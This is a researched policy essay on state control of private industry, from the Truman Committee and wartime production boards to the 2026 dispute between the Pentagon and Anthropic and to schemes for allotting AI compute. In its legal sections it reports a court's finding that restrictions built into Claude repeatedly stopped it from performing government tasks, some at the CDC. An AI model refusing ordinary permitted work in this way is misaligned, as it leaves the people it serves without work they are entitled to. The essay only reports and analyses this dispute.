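In February 1941 Harry Truman, then a little-known senator, proposed an investigation of defense contracts. He suspected that large companies were getting too much of the work and that some companies had won contracts through friends in politics. The Senate agreed unanimously on March 1. It gave him a seven-member committee and $15,000, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. By the fall his budget was $50,000, as the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* reports.

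Truman began with Army camps, which were easy to inspect, and his committee visited nine. He also went on the radio to ask the public for facts about irregularities, and thousands of people wrote in. He said contractors who cheated were no different from draft dodgers. The committee held hearings, published reports and timed its press releases carefully, though its members said they were not looking for headlines.

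Construction at one camp in Pennsylvania had cost more than ten times the original estimate. A contractor in Florida had doubled its profit by using subcontractors, which its contract prohibited. In Missouri the Army had paid for 17 miles of railroad to bring building materials to a camp, but the line was not ready in time and the materials came by truck. The Army changed how it awarded contracts after the committee's report.

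Later findings were more serious. Carnegie-Illinois Steel had sold faulty steel for ships and falsified its quality reports. Defective Curtiss-Wright engines had killed student pilots, and an Army official testified that three engines marked ready to ship could not have gone into an airplane. Some officers said that staff who reported such problems to members of Congress were being insubordinate.

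The U.S. Senate Historical Office credits the committee with saving taxpayers billions of dollars but gives no calculation. Any estimate would depend on a guess about what the Army would have spent without an investigation. The waste at the camps makes large savings plausible, but it doesn't support any particular figure.

The committee was more cautious on political matters. Critics accused it of avoiding evidence from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People that military contractors discriminated against Black workers. When an opponent accused Senator Albert Chandler of accepting a swimming pool from a war contractor, the committee found no evidence that Chandler had tried to help the contractor.

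The waste that the Truman Committee exposed helped persuade Roosevelt to put war production under one agency, the War Production Board (WPB). The committee did not try to weaken the government's control of industry. The public probably found such a powerful agency easier to accept when senators from both parties were checking its work. This is an inference from the committee's popularity, as nobody seems to have measured its effect on support for controls.

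### How quickly the powers ended

Several of the American powers had limits from the start, such as deadlines for returning the railroads after the First World War and the plants seized under the 1943 Act. These limits made control easier to accept because owners did not have to win a new political fight to get their property back.

Most American controls on industry ended soon after the Second World War. The War Production Board closed in November 1945. Right after Japan surrendered, the government let companies raise wages if they could do so without raising prices. Unions and employers had both pressed for this, but workers at less profitable companies wanted raises too, and the wage limits broke down in February 1946. Price controls collapsed that June and formally ended in November, although rent controls continued.

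The quick end to controls helped cause strikes in January and February 1946 that took up 42.6 million working days, more than strikes did in the whole of the war. Chalmers and Derber think that dropping wage controls so early also contributed to the inflation that followed.

Britain moved more slowly, keeping a version of its general power to control industry for more than a decade. After winning the 1945 election, Labour nationalized several industries, but it did so through new laws rather than by keeping companies the government had seized during the war.

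### Five cases compared

| Condition | WPB, 1942–45 | Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | US railroads, 1917–20 | Short Brothers, 1943 | Steel mills, 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier law | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not for retailers | Yes | Yes | None |
| Visible threat | Strong | Weak link to the war | Strong | Strong | Disputed |
| Shared burdens | Draft, rationing, profits tax | Same as for the WPB | Draft, profits tax | Draft, rationing, 100% profits tax | Draft, wage and price controls |
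| Industry's part | Large | Chairman refused to cooperate | Large | New chairman from industry, old board removed | Managers stayed, companies sued |
| Union bargain | No-strike pledge | Company rejected the labor board's terms | Large raises, eight-hour day | Not part of the dispute | Companies rejected the wage board's terms |
| Legislative scrutiny | Truman Committee | Little direct control | Congress set the terms | Debates, but no vote on the takeover | Congress neither approved nor ended it |
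| Set to expire | Wartime powers | Yes | Yes | No | No date |
| Outcome | Wide compliance | Most union demands met, public disapproval | Cooperation, then return to owners | Higher output, long dispute over the price | Court ended the seizure after eight weeks |

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition mattered. The War Production Board and the railroads met nearly all the conditions, while the steel seizure lacked several. The cases are also famous, and they leave out hundreds of companies that quietly obeyed an order.

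The five cases are more useful for ruling things out. Montgomery Ward shows that a wartime statute and a working labor board were not enough to make a seizure popular. Short Brothers shows that a takeover could succeed without an expiry date, at least when the company was failing and the country was in danger. All five happened during a war, so they provide very little evidence of whether people would accept similar control in peacetime.

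### Whether business really consented

In *Destructive Creation*, Mark Wilson argues that business and government were "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". After the First World War, the Senate investigated arms makers whom critics called "merchants of death", and many companies were wary of military work. During the Second World War, companies disliked the paperwork, changing specifications and sudden contract cancellations.

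Businesses also worked hard to get credit for the victory. The National Association of Manufacturers ran a "Production for Victory" tour in 1942, and companies paid for radio advertisements that praised free enterprise. Wilson thinks their version of events largely prevailed. He believes historians have neglected the public sector's large contribution, according to a Journal of American History review quoted by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln.

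Duncan accepts much of Wilson's research but not all of the conclusions. He points out that business leaders headed many of the wartime agencies and that companies came to depend on government investment, which looks more like an alliance than Wilson allows. Some contracts shrank, but others grew, such as Boeing's for the B-29 bomber. Duncan also doubts that the business version was so dominant during the war, since the government still taxed excess profits and seized companies that rejected union contracts.

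The car industry fits both accounts. It resisted giving up civilian production, then made weapons on generous terms. Wilson's case is strongest on who deserved credit for wartime production, because the government paid for most of the new factories. If the public forgot this, later governments would have found it harder to justify control. That might help explain the hostility to Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, but simpler explanations are that no statute authorized the seizure and that the Korean War was unpopular.

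### Whether emergency powers ever go away

Higgs made the best-known argument against emergency powers in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In *Glory Days for Government*, an interview with *Reason*, he explained that the public demands action in a crisis and the government takes new powers. Many of these powers end with the crisis, but some do not, so each crisis leaves the government larger than before, which economists call a ratchet effect.

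Higgs has good evidence that federal spending and taxes stayed higher after the war than before it. Federal spending rose from 10% of national output in 1939 to 15% in 1949, and annual tax revenue, adjusted for inflation, was about four times as high in the late 1940s as in the late 1930s. Higgs also thinks that winning the war convinced people the government could solve economic problems in peacetime. In 1946 Congress passed the Employment Act, which made the federal government responsible for the health of the economy.

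Other economists doubt that wars caused the long-term growth of government. Tyler Cowen noted that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2014) that Sweden had a crisis too, because government's share of its economy rose by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that Swedish spending later returned to its earlier trend. Higgs objected in the comments that the discussion had little to do with what he had written. Cowen's own partial explanation, in *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2021), is that large governments became possible only when communications and organization improved in the late nineteenth century.

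Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, tested the ratchet effect on about two centuries of data from Sweden and Britain. They found some evidence of a ratchet in Britain after 1948, but it came from fast growth in spending during good times. They concluded that the ratchet effect was not a general cause of government growth.

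This debate is mostly about spending rather than control over companies. Higgs himself writes that most of the American agencies that controlled the economy shut down after the war. British nationalization is also weak evidence for a ratchet, because voters had elected the government that carried it out, although wartime control may have made the idea seem more normal. Short Brothers fits his argument better, because ministers took it over under an emergency regulation without a vote in Parliament on the takeover, and the state still owned its aircraft business more than forty years later.

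## What US law allows today, and its first test on an AI company

Some US powers over private industry have outlasted the wars that produced them. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 originally had seven parts. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed only three of them in 1953 and let the others lapse, including the power to requisition property. A president can still use the DPA to give a company orders, but not to take its equipment.

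### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Act's main section, 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets the president put defense contracts ahead of a company's other work, make any capable company accept such a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". He only has to consider the action "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have kept expanding what counts as national defense.

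Officials routinely use the priority power, including for software. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) discusses the work of James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who says they have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs would otherwise seriously disrupt civilian supply. Willful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same penalties as under the Controlled Materials Plan of 1942. The fine is too small to matter to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but the risk of prison might worry its managers.

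President Biden had already used the DPA on AI companies in a much milder way. His Executive Order 14110 used the Act's information-gathering power to require developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The order is no longer in force.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for ten months in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, companies must still carry out existing priority contracts, but agencies cannot award new ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. In December 2025 Congress extended the Act to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

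Congress has probably renewed the DPA since then, most likely until December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, expires that day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The stopgap extended at least one other expiring law, on sharing information about cyber threats, to the same date, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On October 22, three weeks after the old deadline, President Trump invoked the DPA to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). He used its purchasing and financial powers, which would also have expired without a renewal. This is good evidence that the DPA was in force in October, but it does not confirm the new expiry date.

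The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act by five years and change some of its powers. Unless Congress passes this or a similar bill, a lab threatened with the Act may have to wait only a few months for those powers to expire.

### Seizure, communications and foreign threats

The president can also still seize a plant under Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. 3816, which has no expiry date. Truman was preparing to use it when the steel strike ended. The government must first order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized it to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If the company "refuses or fails" to fill the order, the president can "take immediate possession" of its plant and operate it, but must pay fair compensation.

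This wording fits an AI lab badly. It does not mention services, but a lab mostly sells access to a model. It covers the facilities of the company that refused an order, but labs rent most of their data centers from other companies. The government would have a better case if it ordered a copy of a model built specifically for the military, though no court appears to have decided whether a model is an "article".

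Under 47 U.S.C. 606, part of the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close wire communication facilities or put them under government control after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The owners are entitled to just compensation, and the power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. American forces were fighting Iran in 2026, so a president could easily have met the condition. But a data center is not clearly a communication facility just because it sends answers over a network, so the law would be more useful for cutting a lab off from its users than for running it.

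The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency, the president can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has "any interest". Anthropic has investors from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, so officials could probably find a foreign interest. They would find it much harder to show that a contract dispute with an American company was a foreign threat. The Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

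In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not authorize tariffs, although the law lets the president "regulate" imports. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, see the ruling as a warning against finding sweeping new powers in old emergency laws.

### The threat of February 24

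American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself.

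That fall the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company kept them because it thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

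Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* expands on this argument, saying that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or limit an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

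Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise the department would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats could make sense together, although one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. A military that depends on a supplier with unacceptable terms could reasonably want to change either the terms or the supplier. It is harder to explain why ending the contract was not enough.

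### New terms or a new product

Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that the strength of a DPA order would depend on what the government demanded. The government could ask for the existing model without the contractual limits, or for a model retrained to remove its built-in safety restrictions.

On the first demand, the government could say that it wants the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. The DPA lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Federal rules also let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the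 allocation power may favor the government.

Evidence from the later lawsuit makes the government's case look somewhat stronger. The California court found that the limits on the military version were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. That finding helped Anthropic show that it could not sabotage the model, but in a DPA case it would have suggested that removing the limits would not change the product.

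A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe they can order companies to make things they do not normally supply, but Baker argues that the law would need to authorize this clearly. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Anthropic could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear permission from Congress before letting officials claim vast powers.

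The closest recent case is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the request, saying that the government wanted authority Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly allows it to compel companies.

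Forced retraining also raises a free-speech question. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, the government would be making Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument seems weaker for a model that only military staff would use, because few people would take its answers as Anthropic's speech. It is weaker still against an order that changes only the contract.

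Jackson's scheme from the 1952 steel case, which ranks a president's power by what Congress has authorized, would treat these demands differently.

| Demand | Support in statute | Likely position in Jackson's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Government work first | Clear, under the DPA | Strongest |
| Existing model without contractual limits | Arguable, under the DPA's allocation power | Strongest if a court accepts that reading, otherwise uncertain |
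| Retrained model | Doubtful | Middle, or weakest if the DPA implicitly excludes new products |
| Possession of the lab after it refuses a military order | 50 U.S.C. 3816, if it covers models | Strongest if it does, otherwise probably weakest |

The government would probably have its weakest legal case if it took possession of a company without a valid order, because Congress has set conditions for seizing a plant and let the broader requisition power lapse. But Congress rejects a power less clearly by letting it expire than by voting against it, as the House did in 1947. Even clear permission from Congress would not settle the free-speech question, because a statute cannot override the First Amendment.

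### The ban of February 27

No court ruled on any of this because the government never issued a DPA order. Amodei refused the terms on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth gave the military six months to phase out Claude, but said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even for private purposes. Endrias and Rozenshtein warned that the ban could cut Anthropic off from the compute it rents from Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors.

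The day after the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work and said the agreement had limits similar to Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought a court would want to know why the government had accepted OpenAI's limits. The government may have accepted them because they depended on laws and policies it could change, whereas Anthropic controlled its own limits.

Hegseth's March 3 determination relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The first law concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, while the second refers to "any person". Anthropic challenged the designations under the two laws in separate courts on March 9.

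### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the first law on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond before the ban, and gone beyond the statute. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, produced after two of the three actions she was reviewing. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Officials had kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

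Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Anthropic also lost the claim most like the steel companies' case, that Trump had exceeded his authority, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

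The case under the 2018 law went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which on April 8 refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

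On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. This left the department unsure whether Claude would work as it needed.

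The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent. It also rejected the free-speech claim, because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had written the law to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage, and that under the majority's reading it could apply to any contractor willing to enforce terms the department considered unreasonable.

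The words "adversary" and "any person" explain part of the difference between the rulings, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive and the technical risk. Lin noted that the refusals the government cited most often had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Claude's ordinary commercial version. The government's argument is much stronger as a reason to stop using Claude in its own systems than as a reason to bar contractors from all private business with Anthropic.

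On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive. For now, the department can exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin has ruled the wider measures unlawful.

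### A voluntary review that became hard to refuse

While the lawsuits continued, the administration found another way to influence all the frontier labs. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- Developers could ask whether a model's hacking abilities made it a "covered frontier model", a decision for the director of the National Security Agency.
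- They could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- They could work with the government to choose those partners.

The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorized a mandatory license or permit for new models. Companies therefore had no legal duty to take part, but officials could still put them at a disadvantage for refusing. By the end of June some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

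In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report.

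The White House finalized the framework in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. That description is plausible if companies expect to suffer for releasing a model without the government's agreement. But while the text is secret, outsiders cannot see which models it covers or what happens to a company that declines, so they cannot judge how close it comes to a license.

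In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to send sensitive technology abroad. Showing such technology to a foreign citizen in the United States can also count as an export. Strict controls could make a lab lose foreign customers and keep some of its researchers from doing their work. The Act also exempts these decisions from most ordinary court review, so they would be harder for a lab to challenge than the ban on Claude.

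### Control without seizure

The government did not take Anthropic's shares, replace its managers or copy its weights, so Endrias and Rozenshtein went too far in describing the February ban as close to the start of a "partial nationalization". The pressure was more like what the War Production Board put on manufacturers by allotting the metal they needed. An AI lab does not need the government's permission to buy chips, but it does need cloud providers, and many of them want military contracts.

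This kind of pressure is easier for the government to use than seizure. The government generally owes a company no compensation for declining to buy its product, and a company that agrees to a "voluntary" review has no order to challenge in court. Baker has noted that officials can sometimes get what they want just by having a power available. By the time of the February threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. They may have agreed for commercial reasons, so it is hard to say how much the pressure mattered.

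Despite the pressure, Anthropic gave up military business rather than remove its last two limits. A wartime government that seized a defiant manufacturer got the shells it needed, but the ban on Anthropic left the military planning to do without Claude.

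## Applying control to compute

A government that wanted to direct AI work itself, instead of cutting off a supplier, could try to control compute, because data centers are a lab's closest equivalent to a wartime plant. The largest sites use as much power as small cities, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and outsiders can follow their construction through satellite images and permits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that this visibility and the small number of companies involved make frontier AI easier to regulate. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

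But a data center's output is harder to see than a steel mill's. An inspector can weigh steel as it leaves by rail, while an outsider can learn little about a computation beyond how much electricity it used. The same chips can also switch from a hospital's work to an advertiser's within a day, whereas a car plant needed months to switch to tanks. And unused computing time can't be stored for the next quarter, as steel can.

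### Who has the compute

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that is chips it designed. The labs' own use is harder to measure, so Epoch AI gives wide ranges, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

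| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

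These figures are a year old, and the totals have certainly grown since. Ownership matters more here than the totals, because two of the three largest users do not own the computers they use and so could not hand them over.

Most of the hardware is within reach of American law. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% in other countries, where American companies own some of the data centers.

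### Priority orders for computing time

An official who wants raw computing time would send a priority order to a cloud company such as Amazon. If the official wants work done by a particular model, the order would go to the lab, which might then need more time from its cloud provider. Labs would be unable to fill some orders, because when another company sells a lab's model through its own cloud service, the lab may have no operational control over the chips that run it, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes.

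Unless the order specified which work to delay, the provider would choose. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also owns DeepMind, Anthropic's competitor, so it would have a reason to delay Anthropic's work first. Officials could avoid this conflict of interest by naming the work to be delayed. Google and Meta use a lot of compute to choose advertisements and recommend content, and delaying some of that work would cost them money without slowing frontier research.

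The government can check compliance fairly easily, because it is the customer and knows whether it got the computing hours it ordered. It would still need to test the chips' speed, since a reluctant provider could supply its oldest ones.

### Allocation of chips and hours

Under allocation, the government would decide how much compute every large user gets. It could divide the hours on existing chips through orders to the cloud companies, or it could divide new chips as Nvidia and the other designers sell them.

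Dividing new chips would be slower but would take nothing from current users. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 70% of capacity, so a government that directed every new chip for a year would control most of it.

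Private companies pay for this growth. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and would presumably spend much less if officials decided who could use the chips. In the Second World War the government dealt with a similar problem by paying for most new factories itself.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without support from Congress or the courts. Officials would also have to control nearly every large cluster. The top labs do not use much of the world's compute, as Epoch AI found in May 2026, so a lab that lost its usual chips could try to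 rent others.

American export controls are already a crude form of allocation because they limit who can buy the best chips, but smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Domestic allocation should be easier to enforce because chips are harder to hide in a large American data center than in a shipment abroad. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and compare the totals with the sellers' records.

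### Possession of a site

A seizure order would go to the data center's operator, but several other parties may have a claim to the site. According to Epoch AI, developers and outside investors own parts of some sites, and other sites are collateral for loans. These owners and lenders could ask for compensation, as could the tenants.

Seizure would also displace every tenant at once, including those the government had no dispute with. The target could move some of its work elsewhere if it had computing capacity there. Officials would know immediately that they held the building, but they would also need control of the software that assigns jobs to chips. Sewell Avery ran Montgomery Ward by telephone, and engineers can operate a data center from much farther away.

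A seized site would lose its importance quickly unless the government kept expanding it. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a site that held the record when it was seized would have an eighth of the record capacity 21 months later.

For most purposes, possession is therefore the worst of these methods. It makes sense if the government needs a secure site for secret work, or if an operator refuses to obey orders.

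### An illustrative quarter

Suppose a government has 1 million H100 equivalents to allot for three months. Allowing for repair time, each can run for 2,000 hours, so the supply is 2 billion chip-hours. Four agencies submit requests, as agencies did for steel under the Controlled Materials Plan, and a committee cuts the requests to fit the supply.

| Claimant (illustrative) | Chip-hours requested (millions) | Chip-hours allotted (millions) |
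|---|---|---|
| Defense | 600 | 500 |
| Safety testing | 200 | 180 |
| Hospitals | 300 | 220 |
| Commercial users | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Total | 2,600 | 2,000 |

The safety agency had planned to test 20 models at 10 million hours each, and now chooses which 18 to test. The Defense Department has to give up 100 million hours. It had planned to use 120 million hours to train a new model on 100,000 chips for 50 days. It can postpone that training, or go ahead with it and use its existing models less.

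The agency responsible for hospitals divides its computing hours among hospital groups. Each group passes its share to the company whose model it uses. That company presents the allotment to a cloud provider, much as a tank maker's subcontractor presented its steel allotment to a mill. The provider then reports how many hours it delivered.

Some hours would be useless to the agency that received them. Training a large model requires many chips linked together, so Defense could not train one with 120 million hours scattered over a hundred small sites. Epoch AI counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s based on its peak speed, but an agency whose software runs only on Nvidia chips could not use it. The committee would have to allot linked clusters and chip types separately, just as the War Production Board tried to match each agency's copper to its steel.

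The stock would soon grow. If it grew as fast as the world's total, the next quarter's supply would be almost 2.7 billion hours. That is more than the agencies had asked for this time, but their requests would grow too.

### Why the requests would be too high

An agency that expects a cut has a reason to exaggerate its request. If every agency in the example had asked for 25% more than it needed, the real need would be 2,080 million hours, and a shortage of 4% would have looked like one of 30%. If the committee then cut every request by the same proportion, an agency that exaggerated by 25% would get 96% of what it needed. A single honest agency would get only 77%, and would probably exaggerate its request the next quarter.

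Some hours would also appear twice. A lab that serves hospitals might include their use in its commercial request while the hospitals requested the same hours themselves. Officials could prevent this by requiring each request to name the final user.

Exaggerated requests are harder to detect for compute than for steel. A tank's design determines how much steel it needs, but the compute needed to read a medical record depends on the model, the length of its reasoning and the quality of the software. A hospital could honestly say that a larger model gives better answers. Officials would need to run samples of each agency's work on metered chips and record the chip-hours per task. They would have to repeat these tests often, because better software can make last quarter's figure far too high.

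They would also need to know how many of its allotted hours each user actually used. Electricity meters give a rough check, since a data center draws about twice as much power as its chips alone. Belfield describes a more precise method, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to random chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. But the method is better at catching hidden training than hoarding, because a company afraid of losing its allotment could keep its chips busy with pointless jobs.

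The committee might do best to allot slightly more computing hours than are available, as the War Production Board did with steel, and let providers sell any idle time immediately.

### Nexperia and operations abroad

The Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia is a good recent test of how far a government's control of a company at home extends to its operations abroad. Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based company owned by China's Wingtech, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

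On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the government had last used in 1952. The minister feared that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving money, technology and production assets abroad, according to the government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Saha (2025) reports that the order barred Nexperia for a year from moving parts of the business, dismissing executives or making major decisions without the government's approval. It did not transfer the shares to the government or put officials in charge of the company. Formally, the order covered 30 Nexperia entities around the world.

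A Dutch court went further in a separate case brought by some of Nexperia's board members. In October it suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and put all the shares but one under an administrator. Wingtech's side still owns those shares but can no longer vote them. This resembles Britain's wartime power to replace directors, except that a court made the decision and the government says it had no part in it.

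China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese affiliates and subcontractors, which caused a chip shortage for carmakers around the world, according to the law firm CMS. On October 26 the Dutch headquarters stopped sending the Dongguan plant wafers, the silicon discs that the plant cut into chips and packaged. The way out came from a deal between the United States and China, which announced arrangements on November 1 to resume the exports, according to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, after seven weeks, and called the suspension a constructive step. It looks more like a retreat, since Nexperia (2025) said the same day that its supply chain could not fully recover without more cooperation from its Chinese entities.

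That cooperation did not come. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* describes a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company that had severely disrupted production. By May the Chinese business had its own operating systems and full authority over its decisions, and was close to making its chips entirely in China, according to Zhang's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. These are the Chinese business's own claims, but Nexperia's accounts support its claim to independence. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing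 control of Chinese units* (2026).

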